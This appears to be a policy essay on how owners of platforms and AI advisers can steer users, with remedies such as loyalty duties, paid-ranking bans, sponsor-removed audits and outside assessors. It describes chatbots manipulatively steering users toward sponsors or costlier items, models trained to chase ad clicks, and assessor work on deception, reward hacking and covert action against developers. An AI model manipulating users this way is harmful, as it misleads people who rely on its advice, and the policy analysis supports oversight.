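A platform can take away most of a company's visitors by ranking it lower, even without removing it. Google ran a price-comparison service that competed with independent websites, which relied on Google's search engine for much of their traffic. The European Commission found in 2017 that Google had placed its own service at or near the top of the results, while its algorithms demoted rivals. Even the best-placed rival appeared on page four on average. After some of these demotions, traffic from Google to certain rivals suddenly fell by 85% in the United Kingdom and by up to 92% in Germany.

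The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for demoting rival comparison sites in its search results without applying the same demotions to its own service. A search engine may have good reasons to demote a website, and some of the rivals offered little beyond links to other shops. Google appealed twice, and the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the fine in September 2024, about sixteen years after the conduct began and long after some of the rivals had shut down.

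Apple favoured its own products in a simpler way. Cutolo and Kenney report that a 2019 New York Times analysis found Apple's apps ranked first in more than 700 App Store searches. Some searches for "podcast" listed fourteen Apple apps before any from another company. Apple denied that it had set out to favour itself, but it had adjusted the algorithm that summer so that fewer of its own apps came up first. The newspaper measured only the order of the results, so the number of downloads that rivals lost is unknown. The European Union's Digital Markets Act now prohibits the largest platforms from ranking their own products above similar ones from other companies, whatever their motive.

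### Access, ranking and reasons

The owners in these cases controlled different things:

| | Access | Order of options | Reasons for a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | Yes | No | Only through AP's news |
| Railways | Yes | No | No |
| Online platforms | Yes | Yes | A little, through labels and recommendations |
| AI advice | Yes, if an agent acts for the user | Yes | Yes |

Railways could make it too expensive to ship wheat to New York, but they didn't influence whether a farmer thought New York was the best place to sell it. Platforms do influence which products buyers notice. A chatbot can also tell the couple what matters in a mortgage, which risks to worry about and why one lender suits them. They may then judge its recommendation by the reasons it gave them. The e-book experiment suggests that this extra influence is large, since arguing for sponsored books worked far better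 than listing them first.

Influence over reasons is also harder to prove. Anyone could compare the freight bills from Peoria and Gilman, and the comparison sites could see the day their visitors disappeared in their own records. AP did give readers reasons to prefer Hayes, but it printed the same slanted stories for everyone, so Tilden's supporters could read them and complain. A chatbot gives its reasons in private and fits them to each user, so the lender it argues against never sees the conversation.

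However, reasons can also help users resist. A search engine that puts a shop on page four offers no explanation, so users have no reasoning to dispute. If a chatbot tells the couple to avoid a lender because of its early-repayment fee, they can look up the fee or ask a broker whether it matters.

### Why electricity companies did not steer their customers

Electricity shows that customers can depend heavily on a supplier that has little control over what they do. Most households and businesses could buy electricity from only one company, and many could not function for a day without it. This gave the company the power to overcharge them or cut them off, but almost no influence over what they used the electricity for. A printer, for example, could use it to print a newspaper that attacked the company.

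Regulation partly explains why electricity companies did not steer their customers. From 1907, American states began to set up commissions that approved electricity prices and required companies to serve everyone in their area. This limited overcharging and made it harder to punish customers by disconnecting them. But regulation cannot be the main reason, because companies had no way to steer customers through the wires even before 1907.

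The difference between electricity and AI advice as products matters more. Every customer on a power line gets the same current, which carries no message. A traditional meter records how much electricity a household uses but not what for, so the company cannot tell a printing press from a sewing machine of the same power. Customers also notice a bad supply at once, because the lights flicker or go out. An AI provider, by contrast, can read what its customers want, give each of them a different answer, and make the answer worse in ways they may never notice.

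Electricity companies used newspapers to influence people. *Anti-Monopoly in the Media Industries* (Lebovic, 2023) mentions that federal investigators found the power industry's propaganda throughout the American press. The companies needed newspapers because electricity itself could not persuade anyone, whereas an AI provider can persuade people through the product it sells.

Some uses of AI resemble electricity. If a brokerage uses a model to transcribe recorded phone calls, it knows what the result should be and can check a few minutes of it against the recording. The provider could raise the price or withdraw the service, but it would have trouble using the transcripts to influence the brokerage's decisions. The comparison fails when the brokerage asks which of forty lenders to recommend, because it is then relying on the provider's judgement. A firm that depends heavily on AI for transcription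 could be in less danger than one that relies on it lightly for recommendations.

### How far the history applies

Historians and journalists write about Western Union, the railways and Google partly because these companies abused their positions. Companies that had similar power and behaved well attract less attention, so these cases show what an owner can do but not how often owners do it. The cases also mostly concern businesses that needed to reach customers or readers, so they are a better guide to what could happen to a lender that wants chatbots to recommend it than to the couple who ask for advice.

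The market for AI is also more competitive so far. Users can open another chatbot in seconds, while a farmer served by only one railway could not switch to another. But the farmer could tell when he had reason to complain more easily than a chatbot user can, because he knew exactly what the railway charged him.

Effective rules limiting the owners' power took more than thirty years for railways and over forty for the telegraph, but only eight for airline reservation systems. The airlines that lost bookings had lawyers and sales records, and a federal agency already regulated the industry. Rules for AI advice may also come quickly where it harms lenders or retailers that can count the customers they lost. Borrowers who took a worse loan than they needed to would find it much harder to make a case, because most would not know they had one.

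## Measures that would limit providers' power

Borrowers who never learn that they got a poor loan will not complain, so most proposals for AI advice try to protect users without relying on complaints. A duty of loyalty or a ban on paid ranking would keep the provider's interests out of the advice. Other measures would make it easier to leave a provider, give users a different adviser, or keep them in practice at deciding for themselves.

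### A duty of loyalty

*Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), by the law professor Jack Balkin, argues that online companies that collect intimate information about their users should owe them duties similar to those of a fiduciary. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer, must put another person's interests first because that person depends on her and cannot easily check her work. For example, a lawyer who learns from a client that a plot of land will soon rise in value may not buy it for herself. Balkin's reasons were partly constitutional, since American courts strike down many limits on what companies may say but let states punish a lawyer or doctor who uses a client's secrets against the client.

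Balkin was writing about search engines and social networks, but his idea fits chatbots rather better because they give advice, as lawyers and doctors do. In *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy*, Reisman and Whitt (2024) want AI agents to serve their users under duties of care and loyalty. They complain that developers work on what an agent can do and neglect whom it serves. Zac and Gal also think that fiduciary-like duties for AI shopping advisers deserve serious consideration.

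Such a duty would increase congruence, the chance that the adviser and the user prefer the same option. The couple would rely on the chatbot as much as before, but its provider would not be allowed to direct them to a lender in exchange for payment from that lender.

Nobody has tried imposing a fiduciary duty on AI advice, but there is some evidence from human advisers. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (2019), Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi compared US states that place different duties on brokers who sell annuities. They found that a fiduciary duty raised customers' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point, or $500 a year on savings of $200,000. The duty may be harder to enforce for AI advice, because a customer who sues a broker can point to a particular sale and the firm's file on it.

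Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and David Pozen made the best-known case against Balkin in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and that a company that relies on advertising makes money from behaviour that its users might be better off without. If the interests of shareholders and users conflict throughout the business, a duty of loyalty to users would either forbid the business or mean very little. Khan and Pozen also feared that discussing such a duty would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking the companies up.

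Balkin replied that directors must obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, so a statute could put users first. This answers the part of the objection about shareholders, but not the part about advertising. The objection applies strongly to the free, ad-supported plan that the couple use, but less to a provider funded by subscriptions, which could serve the brokerage loyally and still make money.

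### Proving that advice was disloyal

Suppose the couple sue because the chatbot sent them to a lender whose loan costs $900 a year more than the cheapest one. The provider replies that this lender decides quickly and is lenient about old debts, which may well be true. An honest adviser might have recommended the same loan, so the court cannot infer disloyalty from the price.

Fiduciary law has long had a way to avoid working out what ideal advice would have been. A trustee who takes a secret commission must hand it over even if the deal was good for the beneficiary, so the court only has to find the payment. An investigator could likewise look for payments from lenders in an AI provider's accounts, which are much easier to examine than a million conversations.

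Some countries ban commissions for human advisers. Britain stopped financial advisers from taking commission on new retail investments at the end of 2012, and the Netherlands banned commission on mortgages in 2013. The usual objection is that people with modest savings won't pay a fee and so go without advice. A ban on commissions for chatbots could have the same effect if it removed the money that keeps chatbots free.

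A rule about payments also misses disloyalty that involves no payment. A provider could favour its own shop or reward its model in training for keeping people talking, and neither would appear in its accounts.

### Bans on paid ranking

A neutrality rule is narrower than a duty of loyalty. It requires the provider to keep certain interests of its own out of the ranking, as the 1984 rules did for flight screens, but not to serve the user's interests. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies such a rule to the large platforms it regulates, which it calls gatekeepers. As PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* explains, a gatekeeper may not give its own services an advantage over similar ones from other companies when it ranks results, or when it crawls and indexes pages for that ranking.

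Google has had to comply with the Digital Markets Act since March 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google Search breaks the Act by favouring Google's own services for comparing shops, flights, trains and places to stay. The fine for this breach was €460 million (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Enforcement took more than two years, even though search results are public.

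This rule mainly covers companies that favour themselves. A provider that owns no lender but takes money from one comes under EU consumer law, which bans search results that conceal payment for a higher position. If a chatbot's answer counts as a search result, its provider could still sell the top place as long as it disclosed the payment. Disclosure is weak protection when the chatbot also argues for the sponsor, since labels made little difference in the e-book experiment. A ban on payment for recommendations would be stricter.

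A ban on paid recommendations would cost OpenAI little now, because the company promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and the ban would only make that promise binding. If lawmakers wait until providers depend on revenue from paid recommendations, they will meet much more resistance.

Srinivasan, writing as a law student at Berkeley, proposes a milder "assistant neutrality" that would not regulate ranking. Users could easily change which assistant a phone's button or wake word opens, and an assistant would have to disclose the sources behind its answer. She thinks the FTC could require this under its existing power over unfair methods of competition. In 2013 the agency closed an investigation into bias in Google's search results without finding a violation, but in 2022 it adopted a broader view of that power.

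Her proposal avoids having to decide what a neutral ranking is, a problem that troubled the regulators of flight screens, but it gives up most of the protection. The couple could learn from a list of sources where the chatbot found its mortgage rates, but not why it left out thirty-seven lenders.

### Testing answers with the sponsor switched off

A ban on favoring sponsors would require someone to check that providers obeyed it. An auditor inside the company could run the same model on the same mortgage questions twice, once with the records of which lenders pay the provider and once without them. If a lender appears in 26% of the first set of answers and 20% of the second, and the sets are large enough to rule out chance, the payment explains the difference. The auditor could also list a randomly chosen lender as a sponsor in the records and see whether it appears more often.

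An auditor could delete the payment records and check whether the model's answers change. This would detect a preference introduced while the system is running, such as through a line in the system prompt. If the provider had rewarded the model in training for answers that led to clicks on ads, deleting the records would not change its answers. The auditor would then need the training records, especially the rules the provider used to score answers.

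Software could help check chatbot conversations for manipulation. In Zac and Gal's experiment, 265 people had €15 each to spend on clothing from Amazon. Those whose chatbot had instructions to steer them towards more expensive items spent over €1 more on average than those who used ordinary search, and the items they bought were not rated higher. A neutral language model then detected manipulative framing in the conversations with moderate accuracy.

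A moderately accurate detector of slanted answers is not reliable enough to justify accusing a provider over a single answer. Suppose it catches 70% of slanted answers and wrongly flags 20% of honest ones, and 2% of all answers are slanted. In 10,000 answers, it would flag 140 slanted ones and 1,960 honest ones, so fourteen out of fifteen flags would be false alarms. The detector would be more useful for comparing two large sets of answers, because false alarms should be about equally common in both.

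### What the outside assessors examine

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began admitting outside assessors who might be well placed to run such tests, but the work described so far appears to have a different focus. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the work covers model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model games the measure of its success). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces risk assessments by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

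| Assessor | Company | Assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training by analysing the inside of models |
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments |
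| SecureBio | Anthropic | The risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Attacks on models, alignment and safeguards |

None of these published assignments mentions ads, commissions or product recommendations. Apollo's covers models that secretly disobey their developer, which is almost the opposite of what the couple need, because a model that pushed a sponsor's loan on instructions would be obeying its developer. Transluce's review comes closest, because it covers manipulation and Transluce's staff can read the models' raw reasoning, which might mention a sponsor.

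The terms of access would also hamper a commercial audit. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it withholds customer data, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic who says that no assessor at OpenAI can read staff's internal messages. An auditor would naturally look there for a plan to favour advertisers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

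Another difficulty is that many assessors are small and can come to depend financially on the companies they assess, as Koivula and Tlaie warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025). They cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

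On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the first chatbot with that status. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, OpenAI must submit to a yearly outside audit, keep a public archive of its ads and give vetted researchers access to data. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* gives the deadline as January 2027. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

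The audit will cover how OpenAI handles "systemic risks". The act counts harm to consumer protection among them, so an auditor could examine commercial steering, but the auditor doesn't have to run a test with the sponsor removed. OpenAI also pays for the audit. The ad archive may be more useful, because it will show researchers when a lender began advertising, the date they need to compare ChatGPT's answers before and after.

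### Portable memory and open phones

Some measures would lower switching costs, because users who can leave cheaply will put up with less. In the earlier example with invented prices, rebuilding memory and reconnecting accounts made up $20 of the couple's $30 cost of leaving and $20,000 of the brokerage's $60,000. If the law eliminated both costs, the loss the couple would tolerate before switching would fall from $40 a year to $20. The brokerage's would fall only from $25,000 a year to about $18,300, because it would still have to retrain its staff and retest its prompts. These measures would not protect users from steering they fail to notice.

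The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people get a computer-readable copy of the data they have provided to a company and take it elsewhere. European regulators do not extend this right to what the company has inferred about them. For example, a user who told a chatbot that she feared losing her job could take that statement with her, but the provider could leave out its inference from her questions that she is cautious with money.

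The EU's Data Act, as adopted in 2023, lets business customers of cloud services leave on two months' notice. From January 2027, it also bans charges for switching. The Act covers software that a supplier runs for its customers over the internet, which should include many AI services.

Google's AI can use all the functions of Android phones, while rival assistants can use only some, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). From July 2027, Android users in the EU will be able to wake a rival assistant with a voice command and have it act in their apps, for example to book a taxi. One objection is that an assistant that can act in every app can do more damage if someone hijacks it. The Commission says its measures include safeguards for privacy and for the device.

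### Access to Google's search data

Easy switching helps only if users have a good alternative. Chatbots need web search to stay current, and Google has had more than 90% of the European search market for decades. It learns from what its users type and click. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that Google must share such data with rival search engines, including chatbots that offer search. Sharing is due to start in January 2027.

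Hardly anyone accepted Google's earlier offer under the same law, and *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) describes the reasons. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months, and the data was on average four and a half months old when it arrived. According to the Commission, the 30-user threshold removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries. Many people type "mortgage rates", but very few type a question about getting a mortgage after a bank's mistake, so a rival would have learned little about the questions that are hardest to answer.

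Under the new method, Google removes names, account details and other rare terms. It then ensures that every user in the data is one of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Rivals must pass an outside audit before they receive any data, and they pay a price based on the cost of sharing it. They may not use the data to train general-purpose AI models or to copy Google's results.

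American law limits providers less. In 2025 a federal court ruled on remedies for Google's search monopoly. According to Srinivasan's summary, Google may not make exclusive default contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, and it must share some data and search results with rivals. It may still pay to be the default if the contract is not exclusive. The court did not address how assistants choose what to present or which sources they credit.

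| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | OpenAI, for ChatGPT | Yearly audit, public ad archive, data for researchers | January 2027 |
| EU DMA, ranking | Google Search | No favouring of Google's own services | March 2024 |
| EU DMA, search data | Google | Anonymised data for rivals, including chatbots with search | January 2027 |
| EU DMA, Android | Google | Equal access to phone functions for rival assistants | July 2027 |
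| US search remedies | Google | No exclusive default deals, some data sharing | 2025 ruling |

None of these rules prevents ChatGPT or Claude from ranking its provider's own products first. The DMA applies only to listed kinds of service, and Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* reports that a review in April 2026 did not add generative AI to the list. The International Center for Law & Economics points out that a company cannot become a gatekeeper through its AI alone unless the AI fits an existing category, such as search engines or virtual assistants. Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* cites commentators who think chatbots are not legally virtual assistants, because they mainly generate replies and do not provide access to other services. That argument gets weaker as chatbots start to use other services to book flights and buy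 furniture.

### An agent of one's own

Even with all these rules in force, somebody else would still control the couple's adviser. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) proposes replacing platform agents, which serve the company that runs them, with agent advocates, which act only for the user and run on the user's own machine or in an encrypted private cloud. The couple's advocate could visit the websites of all forty lenders without letting them track the couple, and attach a letter about the bank's mistake to each application. Lenders could have advocates too, so the two sides could deal with each other directly.

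Kapoor and colleagues set out what this would require:

- **Open models and affordable computing power.** Without them, an advocate depends on a large provider's goodwill. Governments would supply part of both.
- **A right of entry.** Regulators would stop platforms from blocking users' agents.
- **Credentials.** Each agent would carry a certificate stating what it can do and which person or company answers for it.
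- **Clearinghouses.** Agents' transactions would pass through secure servers, much as card payments do. The operators would watch for fraud, collusion and planted commands, and offer recourse when something went wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues think the clearinghouses would not become the new platforms, because each would have only one function, whereas a platform bundles many. Having only one function may not be enough to prevent this, however. Card networks also concentrate on one function, and shopkeepers have complained about their fees for decades.

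They concede that nobody knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, and that most earlier attempts to decentralise the internet failed. Their most awkward concession is that a company that starts out with loyal agents has the same commercial reasons as any other to change them later. They still argue that agents offer a better chance than earlier technology did, because one agent can work across many platforms and so weaken each platform's hold. The argument is reasonable, but no trial yet supports it.

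Few couples will maintain an agent themselves. They would have to install security updates and protect the agent from malicious commands planted in web pages, and a mistake could empty their bank account. Kapoor and colleagues expect small companies to build agents for most people, so the couple would depend on a small company instead of a large one. That is still an improvement if the agent runs on an open model and the couple can take their files to another host.

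Dependence on the model's maker would also remain, though in a milder form. In 2025 the leading open models came from Meta, Google and Chinese companies. Kapoor and colleagues expected the American companies to forbid uses that drew revenue away from their platforms, and noted that Chinese models must comply with the Communist Party's rules. A maker cannot take back a downloaded model, so its power is mostly over the next version. The brokerage could probably go on comparing loans with an old model for years, but an old agent that can make payments would be less safe, because attackers keep finding new methods.

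### A public adviser

Taxpayers could fund an alternative to commercial AI. Kapoor and colleagues want liberal democracies to build public AI alongside the private laboratories. Reisman and Whitt describe a similar "Public AI" proposal from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, as a useful complement to corporate AI. Swiss public universities released an open model called Apertus in 2025. Besides a model, a public AI mortgage adviser would need servers, web search and security staff every year.

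Public ownership would remove the advertisers but could make users dependent on the state. A government that ran the most popular AI adviser could slant its answers about a rent cap just before a referendum on it. It might also hold the chats of people who were planning to sue it. An independent board and a budget fixed for several years, as some public broadcasters have, would reduce the risk of slanted answers. Protecting the chats would take a technical measure, such as deleting them or letting people run the model on their own computers.

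The other objections to a public adviser are that it could be costly and could stagnate, as Britain's nationalised telegraph was and did. But it could be useful without taking over the market. If it gave sound advice on mortgages, tenancy and benefits, it would set a minimum standard for commercial chatbots, as a good open model does, even if most people never used it.

### Deciding before the AI does

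By its sixth year with AI, the imaginary lender had no employee who could judge a loan without the software. Neither a duty of loyalty nor a public adviser would have prevented this. The lender could have hidden the system's recommendation on one file in twenty until the underwriter had made her own decision. At 12,000 files a year, that would have meant 600 files with 40 extra minutes of work each, or 400 hours, roughly a quarter of one employee's working year. This would have kept the underwriters in practice and given the lender recent records of human reasoning to use in training new staff or testing a rival system.

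Experiments give this idea some support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people make decisions about nutrition with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. These designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than simply showing them the suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard.

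Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can also make people stubborn. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional finding first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Suppose the lender's system is right about 190 files out of 200, and an underwriter rejects a tenth of its recommendations at random. On average, she will reject 19 good recommendations and one bad one. The lender would therefore do better to have underwriters decide first on only a sample of files, and to send any disagreement with the system to a second underwriter.

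Second opinions have a similar drawback. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) found that people who always saw a second opinion next to the AI's recommendation followed fewer bad recommendations but also rejected more good ones. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from a person or another model. People who could choose when to ask a peer sometimes avoided bad recommendations without rejecting more good ones.

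A second chatbot is most useful to the couple when it disagrees with the first, because they then know to look more closely at the fees. Agreement is less informative, since both models may have the same slant. They could also ask for a comparison table, which worked against hidden sponsors in the flight experiments.

A chatbot could encourage the same habit by asking the woman what she thinks about the spare room before it answers. This would be simple to add, but people in the nutrition experiment disliked such designs, so if only one provider did it, that provider might lose users to a rival that answered at once. An employer can require its staff to decide first, but a consumer service has to persuade people to accept the delay.

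### The case for doing less

Rules meant to restrain large providers can end up protecting them. To receive Google's search data, a company needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either two years of service there or, if it is newer, more than €50 million in investment. The European Commission has good reasons for these conditions, because a careless recipient could expose sensitive information about people. But they exclude startups that have few users or little funding, while OpenAI, which reports 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU, very likely could qualify. A measure meant to reduce Google's lead may therefore strengthen the most popular chatbot. The Commission has partly allowed for this by letting Google charge very large buyers more.

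A duty of loyalty could have a similar effect. OpenAI can afford lawyers to document why each kind of advice serves the user, but a small provider may not be able to. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the duty applied to a university that publishes an open model and cannot control how others use it. If it did, the university might stop publishing models, and users would lose one of their best alternatives to the large companies.

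Competition may also be enough for now. While several models are about equally good, the brokerage can credibly threaten to switch providers. There is no public evidence that a leading provider has secretly sold its recommendations. The DMA's first review concluded that broad changes would be premature after only two years of enforcement. Rules written for today's chatbots might also be a poor fit for the agents of 2028.

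These are good arguments against licensing AI advisers or dictating how they rank lenders, but much weaker ones against requiring providers to disclose who pays them and to let auditors test their answers, since competition does little about commissions that customers cannot see. If a published audit showed that the brokerage's assistant favoured three lenders in return for payment, the brokerage could switch to another provider without further help from a regulator.
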